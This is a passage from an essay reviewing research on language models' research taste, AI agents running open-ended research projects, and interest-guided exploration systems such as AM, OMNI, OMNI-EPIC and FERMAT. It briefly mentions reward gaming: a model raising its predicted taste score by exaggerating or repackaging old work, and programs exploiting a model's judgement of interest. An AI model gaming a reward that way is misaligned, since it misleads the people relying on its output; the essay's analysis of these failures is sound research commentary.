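Another way to study a model's research taste is to ask it to choose the next step in a project already under way. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next steps. One step came from the paper's own recommendations, and the other came from a similar paper. The study used 80 pairs from 19 papers and presented every pair to each model in both orders.

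The models chose the authors' direction in both presentation orders for 45% to 68% of the pairs and the alternative in both orders for 15% to 36%. For the rest, their choice changed with the order. Most of the consistent disagreements remained when the prompt was changed, including when it asked the model to predict what the authors would choose. So models that disagreed with the authors often couldn't predict the authors' choices either.

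When models disagreed with the authors, they often preferred to test whether a method would scale or generalise. For example, one system had trained a small add-on to a frozen model. Its authors wanted to build it into existing software, but GPT-5.2 Pro regarded that as mere engineering and chose to test how well the method generalised. Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of option was available, so this may not be a general preference.

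The alternative could also be the better choice. In a pilot, ten people who saw each pair in one order picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed with the authors most, picked it in about 76% of individual presentations, though the people saw only 23 of the pairs. A paper's future-work section is also weak evidence of its authors' taste, because suggesting a direction is much easier than pursuing it.

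Gu, Lin and colleagues (*TIGER*, 2026) trained models to predict which ideas particular researchers would prefer. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 model-written ideas. For each rater, Gu and colleagues trained a separate predictor on some of that rater's ratings. The table shows how often the predictors ranked two new ideas in the order each researcher preferred, which guessing would do about half the time.

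| Predictor trained on the ratings of | Researcher 1's order | Researcher 2's order |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 77% | 75% |
| Researcher 2 | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 46% |

Each researcher's own predictor did best, but the other researcher's was only two to five points behind. The two researchers seem to have had much more in common with each other than with the models. The gap between researchers and models may be partly technical, because the predictors trained on models' ratings also received a literature review and learned from several separate scores. It is also hard to know from two people how much researchers in general have in common.

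The predictors then served as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write ideas:

reward = predicted taste − penalties for poor quality, wrong format and excessive length

The quality penalties matter because a model can raise its predicted score by exaggerating or repackaging old work. In tests judged by GPT-5.6 Terra, they contributed more than the personal taste reward. The full system's ideas beat those of a version without the penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, and those of a version without the taste reward in 51.

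One researcher preferred their own model's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. The combined rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 71%, so the lead could be due to chance. A more direct test of tailoring would have each researcher compare ideas from their own model with ideas from the other researcher's. Gu and colleagues ran this test only with the language models as judges, and all three models preferred the ideas tailored to them. Nobody carried out any of the ideas.

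### When agents carry out the research

The researchers in the execution study weren't allowed to change a failing method. In ordinary research, someone who gets a disappointing result can redesign the experiment or start again, so carrying out an idea involves many more judgements about what is worth trying.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can make those judgements. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first question was how the characters that language models play are structured and can be controlled. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in kind. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors to answer each question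 and write a paper. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results.

The agents surveyed the literature, did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups, and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the program running the agents. The agents' first hypotheses were good, and similar to the ones the human authors had started with. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

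The main failures came between the first hypotheses and the finished papers. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when they didn't work. The agent on the first project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no good detector of this kind existed. Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The instructions may have encouraged this conclusion, because the agent had to produce a paper and couldn't report that it had no answer.

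More computing power probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the second project with OpenAI's own software, spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset than Opus 4.8 did, but according to Kirgis and colleagues it still made no novel contribution.

The agents also received fairly good criticism from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed their drafts repeatedly, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This could mean that models are better at criticising research than at improving it. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewing model would have recognised a good one.

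Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. They have published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation, and they plan to test newer models.

Before the experiments, twelve collaborators predicted what would happen. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that reviewers would lean towards accepting a paper. Of the eleven who described how the agents might fail, nine expected them to get stuck in a loop of technical errors, but dealing with such errors turned out to be the part of the work the agents could handle.

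## Exploration guided by a model's sense of interest

The research agents in those two projects had to search, code and write as well as decide what was worth trying, so we can't tell from their rejected papers how much poor judgement of interest harmed their work. Researchers can isolate that judgement with a removal test. They build a system that chooses its own tasks partly by how interesting they seem, run it with and without the judgement of interest, and compare what the two versions learn or discover. If both do equally well, the judgement didn't help in that setting, even if it looked sensible.

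### Rules written by hand

Programs chose problems by interest long before language models existed. AM, a program Lenat wrote in the 1970s, explored elementary set theory and number theory. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of prime numbers, and normally worked on the one with the highest priority. It used 243 rules of thumb to propose tasks, create concepts and suggest conjectures.

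A typical rule in *Heuristic Rules* (1976), Lenat's account of how AM's rules work, deals with properties that are rarely true. If AM has tested a property on many random items and found at least one success, but fewer than one for every twenty failures, the rule proposes a looser version, which "might be more interesting". The rating for this reason is three times the number of failures per success, on a scale that goes up to 1,000. For example, if AM tests 244 random pairs of lists and finds that two pairs are equal, loosening equality gets a rating of 3 × 242/2, or 363.

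Another formula combined all the reasons for a task into its priority:

priority = (√(sum of squared ratings) / 1,000) × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the kind of information + 0.5 × worth of the concept)

The first bracket can't exceed 1. In Lenat's example, the task of checking the examples of primes has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, so the first bracket is 0.648. Checking has a worth of 100, examples 700 and primes 800, so the second bracket is 630 and the priority is 408. AM would spend about 41 seconds of processor time on the task before moving on.

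AM had some success with these rules. It proposed studying numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. The idea was new to Lenat, although the mathematician Ramanujan had published the same definition in 1915.

The exact numbers in the rules mattered little. In experiments described in *Results* (1976), Lenat changed AM's 5% threshold to 1% or 25% and found almost no difference. The bigger problem was that he had to write every rule and rating formula himself. The rules suited the mathematics that AM began with, but when AM reached new areas, it had no new rules for judging what it found there. Lenat tried to make a program that could discover such rules, which was much harder than he had expected.

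HR, a program that Colton, Bundy and Walsh described in 2000, used a few general measures of interest. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues rebuilt five of them in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). For example, applicability is the share of known items that fit a concept, and comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept, so concepts with fewer steps score higher. These measures require no knowledge of a particular subject. But as a theory grows, the number of concepts a program could build next grows much faster, and preferring simple ones no longer narrows the search enough.

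### Learnable but pointless tasks

A system could avoid defining interest by practising whatever it is getting better at. It would skip tasks it has mastered and tasks it has no chance of completing, but it could keep improving forever at trivial variants. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement takes some practice, so the agent keeps making progress and has no reason to stop. The convoluted theorems from long self-play runs were likewise learnable but of little use.

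OMNI keeps the measure of progress and adds a language model to filter out the pointless tasks. One of its test settings is Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. The agent there is a small neural network that learns by trial and error. It receives a task, such as "collect wood", and a reward if it succeeds.

At regular intervals, the system measures the agent's success rate on every task and corrects it for what random actions would achieve:

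corrected rate = (success rate − random success rate) / (1 − random success rate)

It then updates two running averages. The recent average moves a tenth of the way towards the new corrected rate, and the gradual average moves a tenth of the way towards the recent one. When the agent is improving, the recent average is therefore higher. Learning progress is the gap between the two after a transformation:

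f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − 2p))

learning progress = |f(recent) − f(gradual)|

The transformation gives more weight to changes at low success rates. The gap between 10% and 20% counts about 13 times as much as the gap between 80% and 90%. The formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so tasks the agent is forgetting also get more practice.

The system uses the language model to sort tasks into an interesting set and a boring set, without asking it to score them. The system first puts the task with the highest success rate in the interesting set. It then tells the model that the agent can do this task well and asks which of the remaining tasks are still interesting. Those the model rejects go in the boring set. The system repeats these steps with the unsorted tasks until none are left. In Crafter, it might start with "collect wood". The model would reject "collect 2 wood" and the other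 repeats, and the next interesting task might be "place table".

Finally, the system converts learning progress into sampling weights, multiplies the weights of boring tasks by 0.001, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose "collect 2 wood" is boring and has a weight of 0.8, and two interesting tasks have weights of 0.6 each. The agent would practise collecting two pieces of wood 40% of the time without the language model and 0.07% of the time with it.

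### What the filter adds

Crafter had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones that differed from these only in a number, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions such as "open door". AI2-THOR is a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks the agents learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned once the agent's success rate reaches 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

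| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress only | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Without the language model, the Crafter agent learned five fewer of the 14 interesting tasks and 27 fewer of the 82 tasks overall. The overall result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on which tasks the researchers called interesting. Most of the 82 tasks were repeats that the filter had steered the agent away from, so practising the basic tasks evidently helped with the repeats too.

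However, the researchers had largely told the model what to reject. They gave GPT-3 three examples, in which repeats of a mastered task were boring and everything else was interesting. The GPT-4 prompt for BabyAI also included examples in which recombining mastered instructions was boring. Zhang and colleagues also tried interest labels they set by hand, and the agents did about equally well with these. They take this as a sign that the model captures what people find interesting. But a short program that ignored the numbers in the Crafter task names would probably have rejected the same tasks. The experiment shows that such a filter is useful, but gives little evidence that it has to come from a language model.

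In the kitchen, GPT-4 had no examples to follow. It proposed new tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. For example, it suggested slicing a potato, picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine. The version guided only by learning progress received random tasks, which could require the agent to meet up to ten conditions in sequence. Zhang and colleagues say these were often too difficult, so some of GPT-4's advantage must come from proposing easier tasks. To isolate the effect of interest, they would have had to ask GPT-4 for learnable tasks in both versions and for interesting ones in only one.

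### When common sense misleads

In another Crafter experiment, the researchers added tasks that differed only in wording, such as "gather wood" and "harvest wood". The language model rejected these once the agent could collect wood, and a person would probably have done the same. But the agent couldn't tell from the words that "gather wood" meant collecting wood, so it had to learn this by practice, as it would a new task.

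The agent learned 307 of the 630 tasks with the filter and 302 without it, so the filter's overall advantage had almost disappeared. The researchers then added to the prompt that the agent sees synonyms as completely different, and the number of tasks learned rose to 393.

A judgement can therefore be sensible by human standards but of little use to a particular learner, and a useful judgement need not be one that people would share. An improvement in what an agent learns is therefore evidence that the judgement suits that agent and those tasks, not that it matches people's. These experiments used the researchers' own labels as the standard for what people find interesting. Testing whether the model agrees with people more widely requires ratings like those that Mishra and colleagues collected for maths problems.

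Zhang and colleagues also expect the model's judgement to become less reliable if someone trains a program to satisfy it. The program would eventually find tasks that the model rates as interesting but people don't. They suggest retraining the model on people's ratings as often as necessary.

### Environments written in code

OMNI could choose only among tasks that an existing game or simulator allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) had language models write the environments as well. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, shows a model the most similar tasks, and asks for a new one that is interesting and learnable. Another model then writes Python code for the simulated world, the rewards and a test of success, and gets up to five attempts to fix errors that stop the code from running.

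Another model then compares the task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it seems dull. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on the most similar one. If training fails, the system can revise the environment and try again.

The agent controls a simulated R2-D2 robot that can move, turn and jump. In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross that too. When an agent failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles. Agents learned 16 tasks in this run and failed 6, and the system discarded only one as uninteresting. The final interest check therefore had little effect in this run, although the request for interesting tasks may already have shaped the proposals.

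For the removal test, Faldor and colleagues left out both the request for interesting tasks and the final check. They first measured variety by mapping each task's description and code to a point on a grid and counting the squares that contained at least one point. Tasks covered significantly more squares when the models considered interest. But each version had only three runs. If the researchers compared the versions in pairs, the exact p-value would be 0.1 even if every run of one version scored higher than every run of the other, so the evidence is weaker than their reported p < 0.05 suggests.

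No agent trained in these runs, because the system assumed that each task would be learned. One task requires the robot to pick up 15 pieces of debris on a building site and sort them into bins. The robot has no action for picking anything up, and the code counts touching a piece as picking it up. A task like this adds variety to the map whether or not an agent could learn anything from it.

The second measure comes from five runs per version in which agents did train. It counts tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that an agent solved, and that a language model rated as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system did significantly better on this measure too. But the comparison is partly circular, because only the full system had instructions to produce tasks a model would rate as interesting, and a model's ratings were also part of the measure.

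Faldor and colleagues asked 50 participants only whether the agents had completed their tasks. The participants agreed with the automatic success tests 72.7% of the time, so the archive may well list some tasks as learned when they weren't. The researchers also built a game in which people control the robot and play the generated levels. Asking players which levels they enjoyed, without telling them which version of the system had made each one, would directly test whether the filter selects what people like.

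The effect can be much smaller when the measure doesn't rely on a model's opinion. In Bailey and colleagues' self-play experiments, where a computer checked the proofs, removing the guide only slightly lowered the estimated number of theorems proved.

### Evolving a measure of interest

Language models can also write the rules that AM's author had to write by hand. Tsoukalas and colleagues built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory from a few starting concepts. The program has nine ways of making new definitions and four of making conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle. For example, the program can start from the relation y = x × z and require that some z satisfies it, which gives the concept "x divides y". It can then count the divisors of y and require the count to be two, which gives the primes.

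At each step, a measure of interest helps to decide which concepts to develop. The measure is a short Python program that takes a concept and the current theory and returns a number. The researchers' method for finding good measures, EvoAbstract, repeats a loop:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best measures so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new measure guides 16 attempts at building a theory. Its score is the average number of concepts and statements found from a list of known mathematics.
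3. High-scoring measures become models for the next ones.
4. Every eight rounds, GPT-4o-mini also looks for useful pieces of code in the best measures and saves them in a library for later use.

Four separate populations evolve in parallel to keep the measures varied. FunSearch, an earlier method, works similarly but has no library.

The list for number theory has 180 items from an introductory textbook, and the list for finite fields has 67. (A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, 27 in this case, in which the usual rules of arithmetic hold.) The table shows the average number of items a program found in a 60-second attempt. The program starts with only zero, "the next number" and equality in one number theory column, and also has addition, multiplication and divisibility in the other.

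| Measure of interest | Number theory, from zero | Number theory, with arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| HR's applicability | 5.0 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| HR's comprehensibility | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| All five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Written once by GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Written once by GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
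| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

When the program started with arithmetic, it found nearly three times as many items with EvoAbstract's measures as with the best hand-written one. In the finite field, it found nearly twice as many. When it started from zero, the gain was only 1.4 items, which could be noise, since the results of the four runs varied a lot.

The library of code, the new part of the method, doesn't clearly help. FunSearch did better in two of the three settings, and EvoAbstract's small lead in the third is well within the variation between runs. Tsoukalas and colleagues say the library speeds up the search at first but later makes the new measures too similar.

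The measures GPT-4o wrote without any feedback are better evidence of whether language models have a useful sense of interest to begin with, and on average they did only slightly better than random actions. The evolved measures, which did much better, came from a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, after many rounds of testing. Most of the improvement seems to come from the feedback rather than from an understanding of interest that the model already had. But writing a good formula may be harder than recognising an interesting concept, and the experiment didn't have a model judge the concepts directly.

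The comparison with hand-written measures may also be flawed. HR's novelty measure did no better than random actions, but the formula printed in the paper gives a higher score to a concept that shares its examples with many others, so it rewards the opposite of novelty. If the code uses the same formula, the result is not evidence against rewarding novelty, and the error would also have lowered the score for the five measures combined.

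The evolved measures are readable. Some resemble HR's, such as the balance between a concept's examples and non-examples, while others reward concepts built with a variety of rules. The best ones score equality too highly, which fills the theory with redundant or empty statements. Programs using these measures reached multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors starting from zero, and powers and primes when they started with arithmetic. But by the time a program found the primes, its theory was so large that it did little with them. In the finite field, programs found the idea of adding an element to itself three times, but not the basic fact that the result is always zero.

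Unlike OMNI's labels, the list of items used to score FERMAT comes from mathematics that people had already chosen to teach, although the researchers picked the items. But the search rewarded measures for finding the same items that the final comparison counted, so a measure could do well because it suits that list, without being a good guide to mathematics in general. A first check would be to evolve a measure on half of the items and test it on the rest, and a harder one would be to apply a measure from number theory to the finite field. Neither would test whether the program can recognise a good idea that people haven't had yet, because anything missing from the list gets no credit. AM's numbers with unusually many divisors, for example, would have counted only if the researchers had included them.
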